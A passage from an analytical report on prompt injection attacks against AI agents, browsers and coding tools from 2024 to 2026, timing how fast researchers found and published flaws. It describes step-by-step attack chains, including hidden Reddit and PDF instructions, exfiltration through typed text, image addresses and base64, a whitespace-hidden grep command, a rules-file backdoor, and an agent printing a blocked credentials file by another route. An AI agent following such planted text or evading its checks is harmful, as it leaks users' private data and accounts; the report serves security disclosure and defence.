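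The monitor also stopped harmless tasks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, shared a screenshot of Operator pausing over a phrase the user wanted as a meme caption. A user who dismisses such a warning may dismiss the next one too, although no one in these early tests measured whether people did.

### A leak without a submit button

Rehberger wanted Operator to open a site where the user was logged in, copy private information from it and deliver that information to him. It helped that Operator readily followed links and that it often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing into one.

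He therefore built a web page with a text box that sent everything to his server as it was typed. Many legitimate pages work this way, for instance to save a draft as the writer types. On such a page, the information is sent before an agent would look for a button to press.

The attack started from a GitHub issue, a public post in which people report bugs or request changes to a software project. Strangers can write issues on most projects, and developers were likely to ask agents to read them. The steps were:

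1. The attacker writes an issue that presents the theft as a technical problem to solve and recommends the attacker's page as a tool for solving it.
2. The victim, a developer, gives Operator the issue's address or asks it to investigate the issue.
3. Operator reads the issue and opens the attacker's page.
4. It goes to the settings page of an account where the victim is logged in and copies a private detail, such as an email address.
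5. It returns to the attacker's page and types in the detail, which reaches the attacker immediately.

In the simplest demonstration, Operator took the private email address of a test account on Hacker News, a discussion site. Rehberger reported that the attack also worked on every other site he tried, including The Guardian and Booking.com, where Operator leaked a home address and phone number. The attack did not rely on a flaw in any of these sites, because Operator was reading pages that the logged-in user was allowed to read.

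OpenAI's rule about final and intermediate steps probably explains why typing got through so easily. On an ordinary website, filling in a box is an intermediate step and pressing the button has consequences, but on Rehberger's page the typing itself had consequences. The instruction to ignore text on the screen should have prevented the attack earlier, when Operator read the issue, but it did not. OpenAI had described Operator as trained to ignore injections, with the monitor as a further defence, yet an attack that needed no suspicious-looking final action could get past both.

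Rehberger's other idea was to plant text telling Operator to change information in the user's accounts and press an "Update" button. This mostly failed because Operator usually stopped to ask first. In one such run, it opened the page for setting a GitHub status (a short public note on a user's profile), typed in the attacker's words and asked for permission before the last click. The first time he tried this, however, Operator had set the status without asking, though he could not make it happen again. He also pointed out that some modern applications save changes automatically, with no button to press, so the protection would not cover them.

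The same attack could produce different results from run to run. Some demonstrations worked on the first try and others did not, and the victim's wording affected the outcome. Rehberger described both attacks and defences as probabilistic. An agent that resists an injection once may follow it the next time, so a single test by a user or developer is limited evidence. Rehberger gave no counts, so his post does not show how likely a typical user was to lose data.

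Rehberger's tests sometimes set off the monitor, so he waited a few days to see whether OpenAI would update it to detect his attack. He saw no sign that it had, and his retries often worked at once, helped by improvements he had made in the meantime. OpenAI had said in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) that it could add suspicious patterns to the monitor within hours of flagging them. His experience does not directly contradict this, because fast updates only help once an attack is flagged, and OpenAI may never have flagged his sessions.

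He also observed that the safeguards usually activated just before a dangerous action, after Operator had already accepted the planted instructions. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was trying to contain injections because it could not prevent them. He thought the confirmations were necessary, but that an agent that needs its user to watch and approve its work cannot be fully autonomous.

### Four days or twenty-five

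OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025. Rehberger's post about it is undated, but Willison (2025) linked to it in *ChatGPT Operator* on 17 February, which gives a publication gap of 25 days. Rehberger wrote that he had sent OpenAI the details, with videos of the attacks on Booking.com and The Guardian, about three weeks earlier. That puts his report around 27 January and the discovery gap at roughly 4 days, with a few days of uncertainty either way, though he can't have found the flaw before the launch.

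| Product and launch | Event | Date | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, 22 October 2024 | PDF that deletes the file system public | 24 October 2024 | 2 |
| Claude computer use | Web page that installs a remote-control program public | by 25 October 2024 | 3 |
| Operator, 23 January 2025 | System prompt public, method not stated | by 26 January 2025 | 3 |
| Operator | OpenAI receives the report on the data leak | about 27 January 2025 | about 4 |
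| Operator | Reported attack stops working | about 10 February 2025 | about 18 |
| Operator | Data leak public | by 17 February 2025 | 25 |

The first public prompt injection demonstration came 25 days after launch for Operator and 2 days after launch for Claude computer use. The discovery times were much closer, at about 4 days for Operator and at most 2 for Claude. Operator's other three weeks passed because Rehberger told OpenAI first and published after the attack had stopped working, whereas he and Martin published their attacks on Claude within days of its release.

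The reported attack worked quite reliably until about a week before Rehberger published, so OpenAI seems to have needed about two weeks to stop it. Microsoft took 68 days to fix the image-link problem in Bing Chat. Rehberger's scenario no longer seemed to work, but he did not know what OpenAI had changed and thought it very likely that other ways around the safeguards remained.

Neither gap measures how much effort an attack took or how much harm it could do. The attack on Claude gave control of an entire machine. With Operator, Rehberger needed a specially built page to extract a few profile details, and nearly all his attempts to change account data triggered a confirmation request. OpenAI's safeguards and its choice to give Operator a browser without a shell made some attacks harder, but an experienced researcher still found a way around the safeguards in less than a week.

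## The AI browsers Comet and Atlas in 2025

Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers, and users had to log in to an account there before Operator could use it. An AI browser runs the agent on the user's own computer, where the user may already be logged in to a mailbox, a bank and several shops. The AI search company Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October.

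### Why the rules between websites do not stop an agent

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site recognises the user. To stop other sites from exploiting these logins, browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents code on one site's pages from reading another site's pages. A malicious page can make the browser contact a bank, but it can't read the bank's response. A site can choose to share data with another site through cross-origin resource sharing.

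These rules restrict the code inside web pages, but an agent is not part of any page. It opens sites as the user would, the browser attaches the user's cookies, and the agent reads the result. The model can therefore receive text from a malicious page and text from the user's mailbox in the same stream of tokens. If it follows instructions planted in the page, it can send the mail to the attacker's site. The browser doesn't block this because no page's code has read another site. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, calls both protections effectively useless against this kind of attack. Both work on security at Brave, which makes a competing browser.

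The attack on Operator had already moved data from one site to another. AI browsers make this easier because the user is already logged in to their accounts when the agent starts work. They also meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta without any setup.

Some developers had kept their agents out of the user's own browser. Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* contrasted Comet with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI ran in an isolated browser in the cloud, and with Google's Project Mariner, which was not built directly into Chrome. Beebom attributed OpenAI's choice to the risk of injection. If that was the reason, it did not stop OpenAI from releasing Atlas about three months after ChatGPT agent.

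### The Reddit comment

Perplexity announced Comet on 9 July 2025, in a post that Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* reproduced. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, posted the same day that subscribers to the company's Max plan could use Comet "today", according to LatestLY's *Comet Browser Launched*. Selected Windows users had tried a beta version in June, but 9 July is the launch date because anyone could buy the Max plan. People without the plan had to join a waitlist, Johnivan (2025) reported the next day in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches 'To Amplify Our Intelligence'*. Perplexity made Comet free to all on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*.

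Brave was building an agent of its own, into its assistant Leo, and examined other companies' products for comparison. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer there, found that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. He built a demonstration around a comment on Reddit, the discussion site, and hid the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The attack ran as follows:

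1. The user opens the Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
2. Comet reads the hidden comment along with the rest of the page and follows the instructions in it.
3. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. It opens Perplexity's login page through a slightly altered form of the address. The altered address gets around the user's existing login, so Comet can start a new one with the copied email address.
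5. Perplexity emails a one-time code to the user.
6. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
7. It posts the email address and the code on Reddit, as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account. A one-time code is meant to prove that the person logging in controls the mailbox, but here the agent controlled it. The user did nothing after the first click. Operator had usually asked before submitting anything, but in this demonstration Comet posted a public reply without asking.

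As with Greshake's attack on Bing Chat, the attacker did not need a website, because anyone can comment on a Reddit post.

### Forty-two days and an incomplete repair

Chaikin found the flaw on 25 July and reported it to Perplexity the same day, which gives a discovery gap of 16 days. Brave published on 20 August, so the publication gap is at most 42 days.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days from launch |
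|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Perplexity launches Comet to Max subscribers | 0 |
| 25 July | Brave finds and reports the flaw | 16 |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and ships a first fix | 18 |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details | 19 |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication | 33 |
| 13 August | Brave's last test suggests that the flaw is gone | 35 |
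| 20 August | Brave publishes | 42 |
| by 25 August | Brave reports that the fix still falls short | at most 47 |

Perplexity replied quickly and released a first fix within two days of the report. After publishing, Brave found that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack and reported it again. The last date in the table comes from Willison (2025), who mentioned this finding in a post on 25 August.

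Brave followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure by waiting for a fix, testing it and giving notice. It still described an attack that partly worked, because a test can only show that one version of an injection has stopped working.

Perplexity also knew about this type of attack before Comet launched. It had hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to audit the browser. In one attack described in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the auditors planted text that posed as a user request and claimed that the user had authorised Comet to share personal data with an outside site. A second page used that permission to make the agent open Gmail, collect the contents of the emails and submit them to an address the attacker controlled. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit helped the company "identify and close these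 gaps before launch".

Sixteen days after launch, Chaikin got into Gmail by another route. Both accounts can be true if Perplexity fixed the flaws that the auditors had shown it but left similar ones open, which would match what happened to the fix in July. The audit does not change the publication gap, because Trail of Bits published on 20 February 2026, 226 days after launch, and had tested a version that the public never used.

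### Other ways into Comet

More people tested Comet once Perplexity made it free to everyone. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), published on 6 October, four days after the free release, reported that hidden prompts could make Comet follow an attacker's instructions and show the user phishing links to fake login pages. After ActiveFence's initial disclosure, Perplexity reassessed the flaw and classified it as more serious.

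In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier described another demonstration, which targeted Gmail messages and calendar invitations in services connected to Comet. The injected instructions told Comet to convert the data to base64, an encoding that represents any data as plain text, before sending it out. Comet did so, and the researchers reported that the data got past Perplexity's checks. Anybody can reverse base64, but a filter looking for email text in outgoing traffic may not recognise the encoded version. Schneier concluded that developers cannot block prompt injections as a class.

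Brave found another flaw on 1 October and told Perplexity the next day that it would publish the finding. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe how the researchers put instructions in an image in faint light blue letters on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model with the user's question. The researchers couldn't tell how Comet read the picture, since Perplexity does not publish its code. In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was, and Comet looked up the user's email address and opened an outside URL with that address attached. Rehberger had moved data out of ChatGPT in the same way in 2023. A filter that searches a page's text for suspicious instructions would miss this attack, because the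 instructions are part of a picture.

### What Brave compared

The same post covered Fellou, another AI browser with an agent. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but still treated visible page text as trusted. It also sent a page to its model whenever the user asked it to go there, so the user did not have to request a summary. In the demonstration, as Willison (2025) described it, Fellou went to the address it had been given, opened Gmail, read the title of the latest email and sent it to the researchers' site. He thought this was worse than the attack on Comet.

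Comet and Fellou are hard to rank on this evidence. The researchers attacked Comet with near-invisible text in a screenshot and Fellou with plain text on a page, and they did not report running the same attack on both or how often either attack worked. Fellou's partial resistance does show that a browser can pass a test for hidden text and still fail on visible text. The researchers had also found a flaw in Opera Neon, a third AI browser, but withheld it at the company's request and described it later.

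They reported no test of Atlas, which OpenAI launched on the day the post appeared. Brave's timeline dates the post to 21 October. Willison's notes on the post are dated 10:12 pm that day, about three and a half hours after his notes on Atlas. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, wrote that Brave published hours after the launch, which matches that date. Tangermann, in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, incorrectly put the post two days after the launch.

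Brave's post doesn't count towards the publication gap for Atlas, though readers could take it for a demonstration against Atlas or a quick response to it. The post did not mention Atlas, as Tangermann noted, and the research came before Atlas. Brave had reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the Comet screenshot flaw on 1 October.

### Atlas in its first week

OpenAI released Atlas worldwide for Mac on 21 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Anyone with a ChatGPT account, free or paid, could use it. A chat panel next to the page could answer questions about whatever the user had open. On the same day, OpenAI released a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in the browser, to paying customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans.

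OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or accessing other programs and files on the computer. These limits rule out the kind of attack in which Rehberger got Claude to download and run a remote-control program. The agent could still reach users' accounts on websites unless they ran it in logged-out mode. Willison noted that on sensitive sites it was meant to work in a watch mode like Operator's.

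OpenAI also warned users at launch that instructions hidden in a web page or email could override the agent's intended behaviour and lead to stolen data, and prompt injection was demonstrated against the agent that same day. OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

On the day Atlas launched, a security researcher who posts as P1njc70r wrote on Twitter, now called X, that it was "definitely vulnerable to prompt injection". His screenshot showed a Google Docs document containing an instruction in barely legible grey text. When he asked ChatGPT to analyse the document, it wrote "Trust No AI" instead of a summary. According to Tangermann, the technology news site The Register repeated the test successfully. Tangermann and Dataconomy's *ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (2025) both date the Google Docs demonstration to launch day, so the publication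 gap for Atlas is 0 days.

Dataconomy described these demonstrations as changing the browser's behaviour, which makes them sound more serious than the one in the screenshot. That demonstration changed ChatGPT's answer, but it took no data and pressed no buttons. It probably didn't need agent mode, since ChatGPT could read the document through the chat panel. It counts as a prompt injection demonstration for the same reason as Rehberger's genie in the YouTube transcript. An attacker could use the same weakness to show a false summary or a bad link to somebody who trusts the answer.

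Another user demonstrated an attack through the clipboard. The attacker's buttons on a web page copied a malicious link when clicked. If the agent clicked one while working through the site, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. A user who later pasted it into the address bar without looking could land on a fake login page and give away a password or the security code sent to their phone. Nolan described the demonstration in an article published early on 23 October, so the attack was public no more than 2 days after launch.

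In this case, the agent's action had an effect outside the conversation. Whether the attack was prompt injection is less clear. Nolan counted it as prompt injection, but in her description the page's code changed the clipboard, and the agent only had to click a button that looked ordinary. The attack fits the definition if text on the page persuaded the agent to click. It doesn't if the agent clicked in the normal course of its task, because the model then followed no planted instruction and the page tricked it as it could trick a person. Either way, the theft also depended on the user pasting the link later.

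**A disguised web address.** In Atlas, the user types web addresses, searches and tasks for the agent into one box, so Atlas has to guess which it has received. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), a post published by the security company NeuralTrust, showed how an attacker can exploit this. NeuralTrust wrote a string that began like a web address but contained instructions in plain language. The string was malformed, so Atlas could not open it as an address and passed all of it to the agent as a request from the user. The agent then followed the instructions and opened NeuralTrust's site.

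Jordà worried that Atlas would check such text less strictly than text from a web page, because it arrived through the box reserved for the user. In the Google Docs test, the model treated a stranger's text as if it came from the user, whereas here the browser did so before the text reached the model. Ordinary programming could therefore fix part of the problem without a model that resists injection. Atlas could refuse a malformed address, or make the user choose between opening a page and asking the agent.

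The user still has to enter the string in the box. Jordà suggested that an attacker could place it behind a "copy link" button and wait for people to paste it. He also described a string that tells the agent to delete the user's Excel files from Google Drive, but he only demonstrated the agent opening a site. His attack falls between direct and indirect injection, since the user enters text that a stranger wrote. Samoilenko's clipboard trick against ChatGPT in 2023 had the same structure. NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it on 24 October, 3 days after launch, and listed no report to OpenAI in its timeline.

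| What reached Atlas | Result shown | Effect beyond the answer | Public | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text in a Google Docs document | Planted words replaced the summary | No | 21 October | 0 |
| Buttons on a web page | A malicious link replaced the clipboard's contents | Yes, but doubtful as prompt injection | by 23 October | at most 2 |
| Malformed web address, pasted by the user | The agent opened a site of the attacker's choice | Yes | 24 October | 3 |

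If only actions count as a demonstration, and altered answers don't, the publication gap for Atlas rises from 0 days to 2 or 3. The gap for Comet stays at 42 days, because Brave's first post already showed the theft of a login code. The 0-day and 42-day gaps therefore come from very different demonstrations. P1njc70r needed only one line of text and a screenshot, while Chaikin needed a chain of actions across several sites and then waited 26 days for Perplexity to repair the flaw.

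None of the Atlas demonstrations in that first week took private data from a logged-in account. This is only weak evidence in Atlas's favour, since a few days of social media posts are not a thorough test. Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's safeguards made exploitation harder, but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas produce an attacker's text or use its tools. OpenAI continued to strengthen Atlas against injection and reported on that work in December.

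More serious attacks followed. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, an undated post from a security company's research group, showed two that began with everyday requests. In one, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X, and Atlas sent phishing messages to the user's entire WhatsApp contact list. In the other, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and had Rufus, Amazon's assistant, complete the purchase. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker needed no software flaw because every step used Atlas's intended features. Atlas's restrictions on files and code did not prevent the damage, which all happened on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its post *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

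### A competitor as the finder

Brave had a commercial reason to look for flaws in Comet. It was developing the same kind of product, and it ended its first post by promoting its own approach to nearly 100 million users. Readers could reasonably question its report that a rival's browser was unsafe.

Evidence from other companies supports Brave's central finding. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and shipped a fix. Before Comet launched, Trail of Bits, which Perplexity was paying, had used the same type of attack to steal Gmail data from it. In October, ActiveFence, which does not make a browser, found its own way to plant instructions. Brave also described its demonstration step by step, so others could test the claim.

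Brave's advice is more doubtful. Its researchers recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from page content before passing them to the model, check the agent's planned actions against the user's request, ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email, and keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Willison replied to the first recommendation with "If only it were that easy!", since nobody had shown a convincing way to do it. That objection does not apply to the other three, which do not depend on the model telling the two kinds of text apart. Willison also expected that no one, including Brave, could build a safe agent into a browser. Shivan Kaul Sahib, Brave's security lead, answered on the forum Hacker News that the team knew of CaMeL, a research design that Willison considers a credible approach to the problem.

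In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib also claims that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Atlas's logged-out mode does resemble Brave's advice to isolate the agent. But OpenAI's Operator already asked for confirmations and had a watch mode in January 2025, seven months before Brave published anything on Comet, so OpenAI could have arrived at much of this by itself. OpenAI did not mention Brave in its Atlas launch announcement.

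A competitor's motive has a stronger effect on which products get tested, and when. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib say they looked at several products, including Nanobrowser and Comet, but they published a flaw only in Comet. Brave was planning its own agent and examined Comet for that reason, so the 16-day discovery gap partly reflects Brave's development schedule. A less prominent browser with the same weakness might have gone untested for months, and its long gap would look like good security.

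Brave's commercial interest is not unusual. HiddenLayer, NeuralTrust and Zenity sell security products or services, and a striking attack on a famous browser is good publicity for them. Brave could have embarrassed Perplexity sooner by publishing in July, but it waited. NeuralTrust, which does not sell a browser, published on the day it found the flaw.

Brave later invited researchers to find vulnerabilities in its own agent, doubling its usual rewards. daily.dev's *AI browsing in Brave now available for early testing* describes the agent as an optional feature in Nightly, the test version of Brave's browser. The agent works in a separate profile, away from the user's regular browsing data, and a second model checks whether its actions match what the user wanted.

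## Coding and office agents from mid-2025 to late 2026

OpenAI barred Atlas from running code or opening other files on the user's computer. Coding agents, which Google and other companies were releasing in the same months, are designed to do both. They read and change a programmer's files and run commands in the terminal, a text window for controlling the computer. Office agents work in a company's shared documents, which may include a client list worth more to a thief than the computer itself. An attacker does not have to lure either kind of agent to a website, because the planted text can arrive in a downloaded project, a PDF or an email.

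### A licence nobody reads

Google released Gemini CLI, a free and open-source agent that runs in the terminal, on 25 June 2025 (Mullen and Salva, *Gemini CLI*, 2025). Anyone could install it, so the launch date is clear. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported to Google that the agent could run an attacker's commands without the user noticing.

The attack relied on programmers' habit of downloading a stranger's project and asking an agent what it contains. Tracebit made a project with two files, a harmless Python program and a README, the file that introduces a project. The README contained the full GNU General Public License, a long legal text that programmers recognise and skip. Tracebit hid the injection inside the licence, and Gemini CLI read all of it.

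Gemini CLI asked before running a command, but a user could approve a command once for the whole session. The attack exploited that approval:

1. The user asks Gemini CLI about the project, and it reads the README with the planted text.
2. Following that text, it asks to search the README for setup instructions with grep, a standard tool for finding text in files. The request looks harmless, and the user approves grep for the session.
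3. Gemini CLI then runs a longer command that starts with grep and goes on to send the user's environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server.
4. It does not ask again, because it compares only part of the command with the approved list.

A long stretch of blank space inside the command pushed the dangerous part out of view, so the user saw only an ordinary search. The theft took two messages from the user.

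Only the first step depends on a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, which is that models tend to follow instructions in the material they read. The careless comparison and the misleading display were ordinary programming errors that Google could fix. In the fixed version, the same injection still reaches the model, but the user sees the full command and has to approve the extra programs in it. Tracebit also tried OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, which did not appear vulnerable. Both checked commands more thoroughly, and their models seemed to resist the injection better. Tracebit gave no counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the software around them.

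Google at first rated the report low severity. It raised both the severity and the priority on 23 July, 26 days after the report, and shipped the fix two days later. Tracebit published on 28 July, the date it had agreed with Google. The discovery gap for Gemini CLI is 2 days. The publication gap is at most 33 days, because several other people independently found at least the faulty command check during that month, and one of them may also have demonstrated a prompt injection.

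Google's security team said it relied mainly on sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, and that anyone working without a sandbox saw a red warning throughout the session. Tracebit confirmed the warning but pointed out that the program ran without a sandbox by default, so users who simply installed it had never chosen to go without one.

### The PDF in the Notion workspace

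Notion, which makes software for companies' shared documents and databases, released version 3.0 on 18 September 2025, with agents that work across a customer's whole workspace "while respecting existing permissions" (Notion, 2025). Willison described the first demonstration in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, a post that gives the release date as "yesterday". The demonstration was therefore public by 19 September, and the publication gap is at most 1 day.

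Abi Raghuram's attack used a PDF with white text on a white background. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) attributes the research to CodeIntegrity and says the PDF was disguised as a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent looked up the company's client list, joined each client's name and annual revenue into one line of text, attached that line to a web address and gave the address to its search tool. The tool accepted complete addresses as well as search terms, so it contacted the attacker's server, which recorded the address and the client data in it. Rehberger and Samoilenko had used the same principle in 2023 to move data out of ChatGPT through image addresses.

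Notion's permissions could not prevent the theft, which required only access to the client list. The agent had that access because the employee who asked for the summary did. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which The Decoder called state of the art at the time.

Willison suggested that Notion could close the route quickly by making the search tool refuse web addresses. Notion instead said on 22 September, four days after the launch, that it had improved its detection of injections, including those in attached files, and that users would now have to approve any suspicious or model-written link before an agent opened it. Administrators could also switch off the agents' web access. The approval step addresses Raghuram's route, provided that people read what they approve. Notion promises only that its safeguards "reduce the likelihood of a successful attack" and advises customers to be careful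 with unfamiliar files.

Notion's release list includes a set of agent skills in September 2026 and agents "rebuilt to do more for less" on 19 October 2026. No public prompt injection demonstration against the rebuilt agents has surfaced, but the release is too recent for that to mean much. Whether a rebuilt agent should count as a new launch is debatable, since it keeps the old agent's users and data, and perhaps some of its weaknesses. The same question applies even more strongly to Google's next coding agent.

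### Antigravity's first week

Google launched Antigravity, a code editor whose agents can change files, run commands and operate a browser, in public preview on 18 November 2025, as VentureBeat reported. Google (2025) announced it in a developer blog post dated 20 November, when people were already using it. This report uses 18 November as the launch date because the first finding came before the blog post.

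Security researcher Adam Swanda found a prompt injection in Google's Antigravity on the day it was released. According to his account in the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), he extracted part of the system prompt in a few minutes. In it, Google had instructed the agent to strictly follow messages that the application would sometimes insert inside a special tag, and not to mention them to the user.

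Swanda put a message inside the same tag on a web page. Antigravity did not remove the tag from outside text, so when he asked the agent to review the page, the model treated his message as one of Google's. It printed an outside link in the chat and wrote a new file. The user still had to accept the file, though Antigravity had a setting to skip such reviews. The attack worked every time with the tag and less often without it. Ye and colleagues found that text succeeds when it resembles something with authority, and here Google's own instructions had given the tag its authority. Removing the tag from incoming pages would be easy, but Antigravity would still be open to the less reliable attack without it.

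Swanda reported the flaw on 19 November. Google replied the next day that this was intended behaviour and pointed to a public list of known issues. He published on 25 November. The discovery gap was 0 days and the publication gap was 7 days.

PromptArmor, another security company, showed a more damaging attack in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. A programmer gives the agent an online guide for connecting an application to an Oracle accounting product. The guide has an instruction halfway through, in one-point type, to collect code and credentials and send them to an outside address.

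Antigravity's default settings prevented the agent from opening the file where the programmer kept the credentials. When the agent tried and was blocked, it printed the file's contents with a terminal command instead. It then added the credentials to a web address and opened that address in its browser. Antigravity had a list of sites that the browser could visit, but the default list included a free service on which anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it.

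PromptArmor's example requires the user to have switched on the browser tools, though the company says it found three more ways to steal data without them. PromptArmor accepted the default settings during installation, which let the agent decide when to ask a person for approval. Google showed new users a warning about data theft, but PromptArmor thought it implausible that users would watch every action, because Antigravity is designed for running several agents at once and checking on them later. PromptArmor's page is undated, but Willison (2025) linked to it on 25 November in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

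Rehberger published on the same day. Google had built Antigravity on the code of Windsurf, an earlier coding agent, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, so he checked whether they remained in Antigravity. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes five problems, some of which he says came from Windsurf.

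The most serious flaw let planted text run commands on the programmer's computer. By default, the agent decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking. Getting it to open the calculator would not have proved the flaw, because the agent would have been right to judge that harmless. Rehberger therefore had to make it download and run a program from the internet. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused at first but complied after what he calls a few tricks. He did not publish the wording.

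Rehberger also showed that a person checking the material might not see the injection. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but readable to a model, and Gemini 3 followed instructions written in them. He placed such text in a ticket in Linear, a program for tracking work. Antigravity fetched the ticket through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and had no human approval step for MCP actions. A programmer who opened a ticket that looked harmless could therefore lose control of the computer.

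The two remaining problems were routes for stealing data. The agent could open web addresses without asking, and it could display images from any address, the route Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023. P1njc70r, who had demonstrated the Google Docs injection on Atlas a month earlier, also reported the image route in Antigravity to Google and, according to Rehberger, received a similar answer. P1njc70r's posts may predate 25 November, so the 7-day gap is an upper limit.

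### Why the same company has gaps of 33 days and 7

| Product and launch | Channel | Found or reported | Public | Discovery gap | Publication gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, 25 June 2025 | README file in a project | 27 June | 28 July | 2 | at most 33 |
| Notion 3.0, 18 September 2025 | PDF | not known | by 19 September | not known | at most 1 |
| Antigravity, 18 November 2025 | Web page | 18 November | 25 November | 0 | at most 7 |

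Researchers took about as long to break Antigravity as Gemini CLI, but the time to publication differed because of Google's responses. Google accepted Tracebit's report as a flaw and agreed to a publication date that fell after the fix. It rejected Swanda's report, so he was free to publish within the week. PromptArmor did not report its finding privately, because Google had already indicated that it knew of the risk.

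A developer that declines reports will therefore tend to have a shorter publication gap than one that accepts them. In this pair, users of the product with the shorter gap fared worse, because by 25 November several ways of attacking it had been published and Google had not yet fixed it.

Antigravity's discovery gap is also open to dispute. Rehberger had found some of its flaws about six months before it launched, in the Windsurf code that Google licensed. Counting from his report to Windsurf would give a gap of roughly −180 days. That figure would not fairly measure how quickly outsiders can break an unfamiliar product, but it is relevant to checks before release because the flaws were already documented. Rehberger, writing as an outsider, guessed that Google's security team had been "caught a bit off guard" by the launch.

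### Rules that come with the project

The security company Mindgard found another flaw in Antigravity within a day of launch. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) explains that many coding agents let a project include a file of rules, such as how to format code, which the agent reads along with every user message. Antigravity's system prompt told the model to follow these rules without exception.

Mindgard wrote a rule that made the agent copy a settings file from the project into Antigravity's own settings folder. Antigravity ran the command in that file every time it started. Once the user had sent any message, even "hi", the attacker had access that lasted even after the user closed the project or removed and reinstalled Antigravity. Mindgard reported that the attack also worked under the strictest settings, because the agent changed the file with an editing tool that never asked for confirmation.

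Antigravity asked users whether they trusted a project before opening it. Users of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the editor Antigravity is built on, can decline and still do most of their work. In Antigravity, the agent loaded forever if users declined, so they had to say yes to use it.

Mindgard argues that this is not prompt injection, direct or indirect, because the agent obeyed a trusted source as Google designed it to. Miessler raised a similar objection about Claude computer use, and this one can be answered with the same test of intent. Google meant the rules to guide the agent's work on a project, and no user who typed "hi" wanted a backdoor. Antigravity also presented the rules to the model as "user-defined", although in a downloaded project a stranger has written them. The attack therefore counts as prompt injection. Mindgard's distinction still matters for the fix, because a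 filter that scans web pages for suspicious text would never check a file that the agent is supposed to obey.

Mindgard reported the issue to Google on 19 November, and Google closed the report as intended behaviour. Google reopened it after Mindgard published its post, and had passed it to the product team by 25 November.

In April 2026, five months after Antigravity's launch, the OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) recorded another flaw in the product. Its file-search tool did not check input properly, so an injection could use it to run code and escape the sandbox. Google fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. As with Gemini CLI, the fix was to a program that gave an injected model too much power.

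0DIN describes another attack, in which a web page's title imitates the log of a failed software build and is followed by recovery steps. The agent reads out a secret key and leaks it through an image address. The user has told the agent to do what the page says, so this is less clearly an injection than Swanda's page or PromptArmor's guide. It still qualifies, because a user who asks for help with a failed build has not agreed to give away a key.

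### One report a day

The agents described so far attracted researchers at once, partly because they were new and came from well-known companies. Researchers sometimes took much longer to turn to agents already in use. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report nearly every day under the heading "The Month of AI Bugs". *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the first fifteen, which cover ten products, including ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, the code editor Cursor and Google's coding agent Jules.

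Several demonstrations exploited lists of approved sites or commands. When OpenAI began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023, Willison expected a creative attacker to get data past the check. More than nineteen months later, Rehberger showed that this was possible because ChatGPT accepted every address under a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage. He could rent some, have ChatGPT load an image from it and read the data attached to the request. OpenAI's suggested site list for Codex had the same kind of flaw, and Google repeated the mistake three months later in the list for Antigravity's browser.

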